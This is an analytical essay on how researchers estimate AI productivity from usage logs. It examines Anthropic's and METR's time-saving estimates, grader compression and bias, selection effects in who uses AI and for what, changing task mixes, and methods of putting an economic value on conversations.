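For its November 2025 study, Anthropic had Claude read 100,000 conversations from Claude.ai and estimate two durations for each. The unaided time was the number of hours a competent professional would need to do the assistant's work, given the right skills, tools and background information. The aided time was the number of minutes the user had spent. Claude wrote a few sentences of reasoning before each estimate.

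By these estimates, the tasks would have taken 1.4 hours on average without AI, and the median conversation saved 84% of the time, about a sixfold speedup. The savings varied widely. Claude estimated that some curriculum planning would take 4.5 hours without AI and 11 minutes with it, a saving of 96%. The saving for checking diagnostic images was only 20%, probably because experts already do this quickly. When Anthropic grouped the conversations by occupational task, the median saving across tasks was 81%.

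The median percentage of time saved describes a typical conversation, and it can differ from the percentage saved across all conversations combined. Suppose nine people each save 90% of the time on a ten-minute task, and a tenth person saves 20% on a ten-hour task. The median saving is 90%, but together the ten people save 29% of the time they would have spent.

The aided time is hard to estimate because some of it may be spent outside the conversation. Anthropic told Claude to consider the number and complexity of the user's messages, realistic typing and reading speeds, and time spent thinking and reviewing the output. Claude also had to include time spent implementing suggestions or running code outside the conversation, if this was directly relevant to the task. If the café owner spent 26 minutes comparing the summary with the contract, Claude would have to estimate this from a four-minute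 chat that ended in "thanks". It might add ten minutes because a careful person would check, or it might add nothing.

So Anthropic's estimates may include a little work done outside the chat, although Anthropic says they leave it out. Readers can't tell how much Claude's guesses about that work affected the 84% figure, or whether Claude guessed consistently across conversations.

### Testing the estimates

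Anthropic tested Claude's estimates of the unaided times in two ways. One was to reword the question, for example by asking about an "employee with appropriate skills" instead of a "skilled professional". Anthropic ran each version on 1,800 conversations that users had agreed to share. Estimates from different versions had correlations of 0.89 to 0.93, calculated on the logarithms of the times so that a few very long tasks wouldn't dominate. Claude's answers therefore don't depend much on the wording.

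The other test compared Claude's estimates with recorded times. Anthropic took 1,000 tickets (written descriptions of bugs to fix or features to add) from open-source software projects. Developers had estimated how long each ticket would take and then tracked the time they spent. Claude saw only the title and description of each ticket, while the developers knew the code and had seen how long similar work took.

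| Who estimated | Rank correlation with actual time | Correlation of log times |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shown ten tickets with their actual times | 0.39 | 0.48 |

If the log times follow a normal distribution, a rank correlation of 0.44 means Claude would correctly pick the longer of two random tickets about 65% of the time. The developers would be right about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Both results are modest, but Claude was nearly as accurate as the developers, who knew far more about the work.

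Claude did much worse than the developers on the correlation of log times, which also reflects how much longer one task is than another. Anthropic concludes that Claude's estimates are only slightly worse than the developers' own. That is a fair description of how well Claude ordered the tasks by length, but it is generous about how well Claude estimated the lengths themselves.

Unlike in the main study, Claude had to give a number in the ticket test without reasoning first, and it saw a request instead of a finished piece of work. Both differences probably made the test harder, so Claude may estimate better from conversations. But the tickets were all for software, so the results may not apply to lesson plans or contracts. Neither test checked the times for work done with AI help.

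### Right order, wrong lengths

If Claude doubled all its estimates, both correlations would stay the same and every speedup would double.

Anthropic found that Claude tended to overestimate the tickets overall. It also found that the estimates were compressed, meaning that Claude overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones. A simple model of compression is:

estimated time = A × (true time)^b

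A perfect estimator has A = 1 and b = 1. If b is between 0 and 1, the estimates are in the right order but too close together. The table uses b = 0.5, with A chosen so that the estimate is correct at 60 minutes. It assumes that AI really halves the time for every task and that researchers know the aided time exactly.

| True unaided time | Estimated unaided time | Aided time | True savings | Estimated savings |
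|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 min | 30 min | 7.5 min | 50% | 75% |
| 60 min | 60 min | 30 min | 50% | 50% |
| 240 min | 120 min | 120 min | 50% | 0% |

Both correlations would be 1, yet AI would appear to help a lot with short tasks and not at all with long ones. Most chatbot tasks are probably short, so I expect compression raised Anthropic's median saving. It may also have shrunk the estimated differences between occupations. Claude estimated about two hours for the average management task and half an hour or less for the average food preparation task, and Anthropic notes that the real gap could be wider.

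Some compression is unavoidable when the estimator has little information, because the safest estimate for a vague ticket is near the average. If an estimator minimises its squared error on log times, b equals the square of its correlation with the true values. For Claude's correlation of 0.46, b would be about 0.21, so a task that takes four times as long would get an estimate only about 1.3 times as long on average. For the developers' correlation of 0.67, the estimate would be about 1.9 times as long. Stretching such estimates afterwards would make them less accurate, because the estimator can't tell which tickets are the long ones. Better information would help, and a full transcript contains more than a ticket does.

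Errors in the aided time can cancel errors in the unaided time or compound them. If Claude overestimates both times by 50%, the speedup is still correct. But if the unaided estimate is 50% too high and the aided estimate is half the true value, the estimated speedup is three times the true one. A true speedup of 2 would appear as 6, and a true saving of 50% as 83%, close to Anthropic's median. The real errors may be smaller, but the validation doesn't rule out errors of this size.

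### METR's staff transcripts

METR measured aided time more directly in February 2026. It collected 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January. GPT-4o shortened the transcripts but kept the code changes. GPT-5 then judged which requests had succeeded and estimated how long an experienced software engineer with full context would have needed to produce the same results.

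Besides failed and abandoned work, METR told the grader to exclude setting up the agents and fixing trivial bugs that the agent had introduced. If the agent wrote a long design document, the grader was to count only the time needed to reach the design. Anthropic's prompt contained none of these exclusions.

To estimate the aided time, METR divided each day into ten-minute windows and counted every window in which the person typed at least one message. The café owner's messages at 10:02 and 10:06 would count as ten minutes. The 26 minutes of checking would not count, because the owner typed no messages then. The method therefore overstates the time of someone who sends a quick message every ten minutes and understates the time of someone who reads for an hour between messages.

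The estimated speedups ranged from about 1.5 to about 13, or time savings of 33% to 92%. METR treats each person's figure as a soft upper bound on their real productivity gain. The person with the highest speedup, 11.6, used Claude Code for an average of 11.3 hours on each active day. Taken literally, those figures imply roughly 130 hours of an experienced engineer's work per day, and this person would not have done all of that by hand. The section on economic value covers work that people take on only because AI makes it easy.

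To check the grader, METR compared its estimates with 34 human estimates. Four staff members estimated how long the work in 26 of their own transcripts would have taken without AI, and one did the same for another eight transcripts using the resulting code changes and issues. The grader's estimates were typically within a factor of two to three of the human ones, and the correlation of log times was 0.83.

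METR points out that this correlation is higher than the 0.67 that developers achieved on Anthropic's tickets. But the developers' estimates were compared with tracked time, while METR compared its grader's estimates with people's guesses about work they hadn't done by hand. METR's correlation is also imprecise, because it is based on 34 transcripts from one organisation.

In most of the 34 cases, the grader's estimate was longer than the human one. METR suggests several reasons, including that its staff specialise in their work and so do it faster than a general engineer would. An agent may also break work into small steps that a person would skip, and the grader may count those steps.

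METR also asked several staff members at the end of the day how much faster Claude Code had made them. Every answer was below the grader's estimate for that person, and most were below its 90% confidence interval. Even these answers could be too high, because developers in an earlier METR trial believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

The amount of code could also inflate the estimates. For one staff member, the number of lines committed each day explained about 46% of the variation in the grader's daily estimates. METR presents this as some support for the grader, and it does suggest that the estimates track output. However, AI may use more lines to do the same job. Kwa, a METR researcher, looked at code from the same earlier trial, which randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. Developers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI (95%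 confidence interval; Kwa, 2026). METR told its grader to consider the code's complexity as well as its quantity, but didn't test how well the grader did so.

### Several agents at once

The person with the highest speedup also ran the most agents in parallel, averaging 2.3 main agents active at a time, while the other six people averaged between 1.05 and 1.5. This person wrote detailed plans, let agents work alone for one to three hours or more, and opened new sessions in the meantime.

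When a person runs several AI sessions at once, the aided time depends on how researchers count the overlap. Suppose someone supervises three agents for an hour, and each agent finishes work that would take a person two hours. The person has completed six hours of work in one hour, a speedup of 6. Researchers who measured each session separately would count that hour three times and get a speedup of 2. METR counted each ten-minute window only once, however many sessions the person was using, which is the right choice for measuring that person's time.

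Running more agents may well increase the speedup, but seven people are too few to establish it. The person who ran the most agents may also be the most skilled at using them, or may have used the extra agents for less valuable work.

Each task involves so little human time that omitting a little of it has a large effect on the speedup. The most extreme transcript had a speedup of 196. The user sent two messages asking the agent to evaluate 23 software tools, and the grader estimated that this would take a person 785 minutes, which implies an aided time of four minutes. If the user then spent half an hour reading the evaluation, the speedup would be 23.

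The true amount of time saved may itself be unclear, because someone watching four agents while answering email can't easily say how long they spent on any one task. In its separate update on productivity experiments, METR reported that its measurements of time spent were unreliable for developers who used several agents at once.

### Do newer models save more time?

METR used a similar approach on other people's Claude Code sessions in its pilot with Anthropic. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), Anthropic's August summary of the pilot, reports early results that suggest newer models save significantly more time than older ones. METR also compared Claude's estimates with known completion times from an earlier study of developers and found that the two were correlated.

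The summary gives no figures for either result, and Anthropic still listed METR's write-up as unfinished in early December 2026, so outsiders can't yet judge how large the improvement is or how closely the estimates matched the recorded times. Even if the write-up reported a correlation, that wouldn't show whether the estimates were too long.

Comparing two models' speedups should be easier than measuring either one. If Claude overestimates unaided time by the same factor for both models, the error cancels when researchers divide one speedup by the other. The error won't cancel if people give newer models longer tasks, which Claude would underestimate if its estimates span too narrow a range, or if newer models write more code for the same job.

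An experiment can avoid these problems by fixing the task and assigning the model at random. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) found that people working with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with Claude Opus 4.6, a 1.8-fold speedup. That supports the pilot's finding, but only for the one task tested, making a model-training script run faster.

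### Predicting human task time

Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) found the same two faults, compression and overestimation, in different models. In *BRIDGE*, they asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to predict how long people would take on benchmark tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues that annotators had sorted into four time bands, the predictions were compressed and separated the longer bands poorly. On Cybench, a set of security puzzles from hacking competitions, the models got the general order right but consistently overestimated the times.

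The prompts included example tasks spanning the range of difficulty, so examples alone don't fix the problem. That matches Anthropic's result with ten sample tickets. But on Cybench, some of the overestimation may be legitimate, because the recorded time is that of the first competitor to solve the puzzle, and an ordinary expert would usually need longer.

BRIDGE itself predicts human time from which models succeed at a task, without asking any model for a duration. It assumes that the probability of success is:

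P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. Liu and colleagues estimated these values from many models' results, then used METR's tasks, which have known human times, to convert difficulty into time. Each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to about 2.26 times as much human time. For the Cybench puzzles that at least one model had solved, 92% of the predictions were between half and twice the recorded time.

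Researchers can't apply this method directly to conversation logs, because it requires many models to attempt the same task and a reliable way to check each result. The café owner's contract appears only once, and nobody knows whether the summary was right. Researchers could still use the method to help build a larger set of tasks with approximate human times, then test a grader on those tasks.

Any such test also has to specify whose time the grader should estimate. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the human times are for someone with little or no prior context, such as a new hire. Anthropic told Claude to assume the person has all relevant context, so even if a grader followed those instructions perfectly, its estimates would look too low compared with METR's times.

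People with similar context also work at different speeds. METR uses its human times to calculate time horizons, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the spread between people would change these horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR also averages only the successful human attempts. Taking the failed ones into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Logs have a similar problem, because some users couldn't have done the task alone. If a user has never programmed, an estimate of "four hours unaided" is really the time that someone who can program would need.

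Recorded times are scarcer outside software. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a benchmark of long office tasks, timed 20 people working without AI. At least two people did each task, and the benchmark uses the average of the two fastest valid times. Researchers could test a grader against these averages, although using the fastest times makes them somewhat shorter than a typical junior worker would need.

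*Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) has a model play a worker being interviewed by a labour economist, instead of using logs. The model lists the steps of a job task, the minutes each one takes and the minutes a chatbot would save. This breakdown shows where the supposed saving comes from, so a programmer could object that a particular step takes an hour instead of ten minutes. But the model makes up the durations, so their total is no more reliable than a single guess.

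Models are also poor at estimating their own running time. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, found that GPT-5's predictions were typically about six times too long. Estimating how long people take is a different skill, and models can learn about human times from their training text. But aided time can include waiting for an agent, and timestamps are a better source for that wait than a model's guess.

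### A sensitivity example

The following example shows how much these errors could matter together. All of the inputs are illustrative.

In a hypothetical example, a grader reads a log and estimates that a task would take 90 minutes without AI and 18 minutes with it, a saving of 80%. However, the user also spent 20 minutes checking the output, and the task would really have taken only 60 minutes without AI. A third of such attempts also fail, after which the user does the whole task by hand. The table shows the saving as each of these changes is added.

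| Change | Unaided time | Average aided time | Time savings | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader's estimates | 90 min | 18 min | 80% | 5.0 |
| Add 20 minutes of checking | 90 min | 38 min | 58% | 2.4 |
| Correct the unaided time to 60 minutes | 60 min | 38 min | 37% | 1.6 |
| A third of attempts fail | 60 min | 58 min | 3% | 1.03 |

In the last row, every attempt takes 38 minutes of chatting and checking, and one in three adds another 60 minutes of manual work. The average is 38 + 60/3 = 58 minutes. In general:

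time savings = 1 − (chat time + checking time) / unaided time − failure rate

Each percentage point of failure reduces the time savings by one percentage point, because the user still has to do that share of the work by hand. With the other inputs in the table, AI would waste time if the failure rate were above 37%.

The corrections also interact. Reducing the unaided time from 90 to 60 minutes lowers the estimated savings by 21 percentage points when checking time is included, but by only 10 points when it isn't. Overestimating the unaided time therefore inflates the estimated savings more for work that people check carefully.

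Under milder assumptions, most of the saving remains. If checking takes five minutes, the estimate of 90 minutes without AI is accurate, and 10% of attempts fail, AI reduces the time needed by 64%. If the grader had underestimated a long task that really takes 120 minutes without AI, the reduction would be 35% even with 20 minutes of checking and a third of attempts failing.

The failure rate in this formula applies when users redo failed work, but neither Anthropic's method nor METR's counts failures that way. For example, a user might spend 18 minutes with AI on each of three tasks that would each take 90 minutes without it, and one might fail. Anthropic's prompt for estimating time doesn't mention failure, so Claude could credit all three tasks, giving 270 minutes of work for 54 minutes of effort, a speedup of 5. METR's grader would credit only the two successes, for a speedup of 3.3.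 If the user then did the failed task by hand, all three would have taken 144 minutes instead of 270, a speedup of 1.9.

METR's figure is correct if the user dropped the failed task, since only two tasks' worth of work got done. A log that ends with the failure doesn't show whether the user dropped the task or spent the next 90 minutes doing it.

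## Which tasks and users appear in the logs

Estimates of success rates and time savings cover only the conversations in the sample. The café owner's chat could be there because the owner thought a chatbot could handle the contract, still had an account, and used a product whose logs the company may study, and because the chat was picked at random. Each of these conditions excludes some people or tasks, so the estimates can differ from what AI would achieve across everyone's work.

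### Four filters

People choose which tasks to bring to AI, and if they avoid the ones it is likely to fail, the success rate in the logs will be too high. Time savings will probably look too high as well, because people have little reason to use a chatbot for something they can do faster without one.

But people also bring tasks that may fail when success would save them enough time. If users redo failed work themselves, an attempt saves time on average whenever the chance of success is greater than the time the attempt takes divided by the time the task takes without AI. When an attempt takes 10 minutes, a 12-minute task is worth bringing only if the chance of success is above 83%, while a two-hour task is worth bringing if it is above 8%. Users who reason this way will bring long tasks that often fail, which lowers the success rate. Similarly, in Anthropic's January data, countries whose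 users wrote more sophisticated prompts had lower success rates, possibly because those users attempted harder tasks.

Some people never start using AI, and others stop. Users who leave after poor results no longer add failures to the logs, so the success rate and time savings of those who remain go up. It is harder to say what people who never started would add. Some have work that AI can't do, while others might do well but haven't tried it or aren't allowed to. (Trials can have the opposite problem, since some developers refuse to work without AI.)

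Whose logs a company may study depends on its products and contracts. The January chat sample covered Claude's Free, Pro and Max plans, and the API sample covered only requests sent directly to Anthropic. Employees on business plans may have better tools and documents to give Claude, or stricter checks that add to the time a task takes with Claude's help, so it is unclear which way leaving them out biases the estimates.

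Sampling by conversation gives heavy users more weight. Suppose one person has 50 conversations in a week and succeeds in 80% of them, while 50 people have one conversation each and half of them succeed. The success rate is 65% averaged over conversations but about 51% averaged over people. Anthropic says its past work found no substantive difference between sampling conversations at random and balancing the sample by user, so the real effect may be much smaller than in this example.

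| Filter | Likely effect on success | Likely effect on time savings |
|---|---|---|
| People choose their tasks | Up if they avoid likely failures, down if they gamble on long tasks | Up |
| Dissatisfied users leave | Up | Up |
| Some people never start | Unclear | Unclear |
| The company studies only some products | Unclear | Unclear |
| Heavy users count more | Probably up, unless they attempt harder work | Probably up |

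### Success and task length in real use

METR bases its time horizons on tasks that it assigns to models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, used 170 tasks in research and software engineering. METR records which attempts succeed and fits a curve that predicts success from how long the task takes a skilled person. The time horizon is the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50%.

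In January 2026 Anthropic drew a similar graph from its logs. It grouped conversations by O*NET task, plotted each task's success rate against its average unaided time, and fitted a straight line. On the API, success fell from around 60% for tasks under an hour to roughly 45% for tasks over five hours, and the line crossed 50% at 3.5 hours. On Claude.ai, success fell so slowly that the line reached 50% only when Anthropic extended it to about 19 hours. METR's figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model at the time, was 2 hours.

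| | API logs | Claude.ai logs | METR's tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% point | 3.5 hours | About 19 hours, by extrapolation | 2 hours |
| Who chose the tasks | Customers | Users | METR |
| Human help along the way | Not within a single record | Yes | No |
| Source of unaided times | Claude's estimates | Claude's estimates | Mostly timed human attempts |
| Who or what judged success | Claude | Claude | Mostly automatic scoring |
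| One data point | Average for an O*NET task | Average for an O*NET task | One specific task |

The choice of tasks alone could produce a large gap. METR found that GPT-5, whose time horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If users learned to recognise the tasks it always failed and stopped bringing them, and the model succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, its success rate on the remaining tasks would be 75%, with no change in the model or the length of the tasks.

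The 3.5-hour figure also isn't the length at which half of API requests fail. The average API record had an unaided time of 1.7 hours, and only 49% of records succeeded. A straight line fitted to individual records would pass through the point where those two averages meet, so if it sloped downward, it would cross 50% before 1.7 hours. Anthropic's line crosses 50% later, probably because it is based on O*NET tasks, so a rare task may count as much as a common one.

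The 19-hour figure is even less certain, because a small change in a shallow slope greatly changes when the line crosses 50%. A line that starts at 69% and falls by one percentage point per hour reaches 50% at 19 hours. If it fell by 1.5 points per hour, it would reach 50% in under 13 hours.

Anthropic suggests that success falls slowly on Claude.ai because conversation breaks a complex task into smaller steps. That may be part of the reason, but success can also fall slowly without it. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), researchers chose tasks based on O*NET, and workers judged models' answers to them. A tenfold increase in task length lowered the log-odds of an acceptable answer by 0.27, enough to reduce a 60% success rate to about 53%. The relationship may not be linear. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 of METR's tasks and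 found that length made almost no difference to difficulty for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, but did matter for shorter and longer tasks.

### Current measurements

None of these 50% points describes today's models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 just after the week it had sampled for the January report, and METR's figure for that model was already about 5 hours. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its set of tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that public models were still improving quickly at skills relevant to AI research, and that these skills were getting harder to measure. The growth rate of the horizons is more certain than their length, because their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's reanalysis.

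Task lengths estimated from real use were longer than METR's in January but shorter by autumn. OpenAI estimated how often coding agents completed its own researchers' tasks without human help, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would need. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%.

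In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) concludes from the OpenAI figures and similar ones from Google that METR's chart badly misleads people about what AI can do. By Naam's calculation, METR-based estimates of the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time are 33 times those from OpenAI's data. Naam has a good argument against assuming that a model with a 16-hour horizon can do most 16-hour jobs. METR similarly warns that its tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and that agents do worse on messier ones.

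Both measurements could be right despite the gap. OpenAI's October figures count only tasks completed without human intervention, and people often intervene. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report covering January to July, found that in the most recent six months people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Counting only the unaided successes would therefore cut the success rate by more than half. Some of the tasks where people stepped in might have succeeded anyway if the researcher had waited. Researchers may also give agents tasks close to the limit of what they can do, since they lose little if an attempt fails.

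### A better model with a lower success rate

A new model can do better than an old one at every kind of task and still have a lower overall success rate. This can happen if users brought the old model mostly easy tasks but trust the new one with more hard ones.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Success on easy tasks | 90% | 95% |
| Success on hard tasks | 60% | 70% |
| Mix of easy and hard tasks | 80/20 | 50/50 |
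| Overall success | 84% | 82.5% |

The overall rates are averages weighted by the mix:

old model: 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84%

new model: 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 70% = 82.5%

With these success rates, the new model looks worse than the old one if hard tasks make up more than 44% of its work, even though it may be far more useful. If easy tasks take a person 30 minutes and hard ones three hours, the work completed per 100 tasks rises from 72 hours with the old model to about 129 with the new one.

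Anthropic warns that, for this reason, its graph of success against task length might not improve with better models. EconoTimes reports a similar caution from OpenAI, whose researchers may have changed which tasks they assigned to agents between March and October. OpenAI partly addresses this by grouping tasks by length. Success rose in both groups, but the tasks within each group could still have become harder or easier. Success also varied by type of work. EconoTimes reports that from August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the code that runs and serves models.

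The same problem affects comparisons between models available at the same time. According to Anthropic's March report, 34% of software developer tasks on Claude.ai in February 2026 involved Opus, then the company's most capable type of model, compared with 12% of tutoring tasks. A simple comparison of success rates could make Opus look worse than a cheaper model because people choose Opus for harder work.

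### When the mix of tasks changes

Coding work has been moving from Claude.ai to the API, largely through Claude Code. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computer and mathematical tasks fell by 18% on Claude.ai and rose by 14% on the API, according to Anthropic. The move can change both products' success rates without Claude getting better or worse at any task.

If some software requests moved from Claude.ai to the API, the average success rate could rise on both products, even if every conversation went exactly as before. In the January data, software requests on Claude.ai had a 61% success rate, below the Claude.ai average of 67% and above the API average of 49%. If each product had 100 conversations and 10 of these software requests moved to the API with the same success rate, the Claude.ai average would rise to 67.7% and the API average to 50.1%.

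In practice, the success rate for software requests would change, because Claude Code splits a coding job into smaller API calls and Anthropic labels each call as a separate task. One conversation about a bug might become 30 records, most of them for routine steps such as reading a file. Each step would take a person less time without AI than the whole job, and the job has 30 chances to enter the sample instead of one.

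Coursework also fell from 19% of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025 to 12% in February 2026, while personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Anthropic attributes part of this to winter breaks and to new, more casual users. Everyday personal requests had a 78% success rate in January, so a larger share of them could raise the average success rate even if Claude had not improved.

The mix of tasks in a sample also depends on which days it covers. In Anthropic's June report, personal use rose from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, and tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April as on an average day in May. The earlier reports each used about a week of data. A full week balances weekdays and weekends, but it can still coincide with a holiday or a tax deadline.

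### Do people get better at using Claude?

In Anthropic's March 2026 report, people who had signed up at least six months earlier had a success rate about 5 percentage points higher than that of newer users. The gap was about 3 points when comparing users on the same task, and about 4 points with all the controls.

Anthropic also compared people within narrow groups of requests, such as financial modelling for specific companies. Task choice therefore explains some of the gap, but not most of it.

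One possible explanation is learning. Longer-standing users were less likely to hand a whole task to Claude and more likely to work through it in several rounds, as one might expect of people who had learned where Claude makes mistakes. They also used Claude more for work and wrote more sophisticated prompts.

Experienced users may also succeed more often because satisfied users are more likely to stay. Suppose 1,000 people sign up, of whom 500 succeed in 50% of their conversations and 500 in 80%, and nobody improves. New users average 65%. If 200 of the less successful group and 400 of the more successful group are still active after six months, the remaining users average 70%, which is 5 points higher than the average for new users.

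The controls don't rule this out. If Claude does badly at one analyst's financial models and well at another's, the first analyst may leave, and a comparison limited to financial modelling will still favour those who stayed. But success would have to affect retention strongly to explain the whole gap, as in the example, where successful users were twice as likely to stay. At Google, Nam and colleagues found only a weak link between how happy developers sounded and whether they later used the company's coding assistant, though people can drop a consumer chatbot more easily than a tool at work.

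Early adopters may also have been better at using AI from the start. Many were technical, and people who sign up for a new AI product in its first year probably differ from those who join later. Anthropic acknowledges both alternatives and describes its results as consistent with learning. That description is fair, but the results are about as consistent with a mixture of all three explanations, and the data don't show how much each contributes.

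### Fixed mixes, reweighting and following users

The simplest remedy for a changing mix is to hold it fixed. Researchers calculate success separately for each kind of task and then apply the same weights to both periods:

adjusted success rate = Σₖ wₖ × sₖ

Here wₖ is the fixed weight for task type k and sₖ is the success rate for that type. With the old 80/20 mix, the new model scores 90% and the old model 84%. With the new 50/50 mix, they score 82.5% and 75%. The improvement is 6 percentage points with the old mix and 7.5 with the new one, so a published figure should be reported with the mix used to calculate it. METR (2026) reached a related conclusion when it updated its benchmark, and stressed the need to define the distribution of tasks it wanted to measure.

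A fixed mix works only if the tasks in each category stay about as hard as before. "Modify software to correct errors" could mean fixing a typo one year and spending a week looking for a fault the next. Finer categories would help, but many would contain fewer than the 15 conversations Anthropic requires for privacy.

Researchers can avoid this problem by giving both models identical requests, as Potts and Sudhof did when they had newer models answer old WildChat messages. This works well for single messages, but in a longer conversation the user's second message responds to the old model's first answer and may make no sense after a different one. Researchers can also assign real work to every model. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee. Assigning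 the tasks removes users' choice of tasks from the comparison, but the results apply to one employer's work.

Reweighting adjusts for unrepresentative users by giving each person a weight equal to their group's share of the target population divided by its share of the sample. Women made up 12% of the people in Anthropic's linked survey. For women to count for half, each woman would need a weight of about 4.2 and each man about 0.57. This could change the estimates, since Anthropic found that women used Claude Code less and worked with Claude more iteratively, even after accounting for occupation. The 9,700 weighted responses would be only about as precise as 4,100 from a balanced sample.

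The same method can reduce the influence of heavy users by weighting each conversation by one over the number of conversations its user had. But reweighting assumes that the people in the sample resemble the missing people in their group. For example, women who use Claude and answer surveys may differ from women who don't. Reweighting also can't account for tasks that never appear in the logs.

Following the same users over time removes stable differences between people, such as technical skill, that could explain the gap between newer and longer-standing users. It doesn't by itself isolate learning, because someone may succeed more often in August than in February if the model has improved. Researchers could compare that person's change with the difference between people who were new in February and people who were new in August, or include only people who used the same model throughout.

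They would also need to keep the early conversations of people who later left. Anthropic could take everyone who signed up in one month and compare the first-week success of those still active six months later with that of the whole group. If those who stayed were already 5 points ahead in their first week, the departure of less successful users could explain the whole gap. If they started at the same level as the whole group and later did better than new users on the same model, learning would be the better explanation.

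## From hours saved to economic value

An hour saved on a supply contract may be worth more than an hour saved on a birthday poem, so time savings alone don't measure how much AI has helped. To compare such tasks, researchers put a price on each conversation. They can multiply the time the task would take without AI by a wage, estimate what a freelancer would charge for the same job, or find out what the user would pay for it.

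### Three prices for one conversation

In its November 2025 study, Anthropic matched conversations to occupational tasks and multiplied the time each task would take without AI by the occupation's average hourly wage. The work in an average conversation came to $55. Management tasks averaged $133, legal tasks $119 and food preparation tasks $8.

These are prices for the whole job, not for the time AI saved. At the median saving of 84%, the user spends 16% of the time the job would take without AI. If the user's time costs as much as the professional's, the user's own work accounts for about $9 of the $55, and the saving is about $46.

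A wage is the cost of producing something, which can differ from what the result is worth. If a professional would need an hour to write a poem for a cat's birthday, the wage method values the poem at an hour of a writer's pay, even if nobody would have paid for it. The method also assumes that Claude's work is as good as a professional's. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its estimates too high where the assumption is false, and that leaving out the extra cost of hiring someone and explaining the job makes them too low.

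For its Claude Code study, Anthropic estimated what each session's work would cost on a freelance marketplace, using a public dataset of real job postings to calibrate the prices. The average value of a session rose by 27% between October 2025 and April 2026. It rose by 43% for sessions spent building software and by 32% for sessions spent fixing it, so the overall increase doesn't come only from a change in the mix of work.

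A freelance price covers overheads as well as labour, and it shows that some client was willing to pay for similar work. But clients post only the jobs they think are worth paying for, and much of the work in coding sessions would never be posted. AI may also push the price down, since few people will pay $200 for a script they can get from Claude in ten minutes. And if newer models write more code for the same job, a model grader may price the session higher. Anthropic calls its prices coarse and uses them mainly to compare tasks, not as literal dollar values.

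Economists would usually prefer to know the most a user would pay to have the conversation, or the least they would accept to go without it. The second amount is often larger, partly because people can't pay more than they have. Both amounts reflect whether the user wanted the task done at all, but neither is in the log.

Subscription prices are some evidence of what conversations are worth to users. Someone who pays $20 a month and has 100 conversations probably expects them to be worth at least 20 cents each on average. Todd argues in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the price of AI is more likely to be below its value than above it, because companies compete fiercely with open-source models. A company could learn more by offering a random sample of subscribers real money to give up access for a month. But it would learn only the total value of a month's conversations,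 as judged by people who may not know which answers were wrong.

The three methods could give very different prices for the café owner's contract summary:

| Method | Possible price | Assumption about quality | Assumption about demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage | $66, for one hour at the rate implied by Anthropic's legal figures | As good as a professional's work | Someone would otherwise have spent the hour |
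| Market price | $300, the lawyer's fee | Good enough for a paying client | The owner would otherwise have hired the lawyer |
| Willingness to pay | $10, if the owner would otherwise have skimmed the contract | As good as the owner believes | The owner's own choice determines the price |

### Work that people do only because AI makes it cheap

Valuing AI's help at wages or market prices overstates the gain when people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. This is called task substitution, and the overstatement it causes has exact limits.

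Suppose a task takes 90 minutes without AI and 18 minutes with it. Let V be the value of the finished task, measured as the number of minutes the user would give up to have it done. If V is above 90, the user would have done the task anyway, and AI saves them 72 minutes. If the user would not have spent 90 minutes on it but does spend 18, V must be between 18 and 90. The gain is V minus the 18 minutes spent, so it is between 0 and 72 minutes. For any task that someone does with AI:

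gain = min(V, unaided time) − aided time

| Value of the finished task | Done without AI? | Estimated saving | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 min | Yes | 72 min | 72 min |
| 60 min | No | 72 min | 42 min |
| 20 min | No | 72 min | 2 min |

If the values of the substituted tasks were spread evenly between 18 and 90 minutes, the average gain would be 36 minutes, half the estimated saving.

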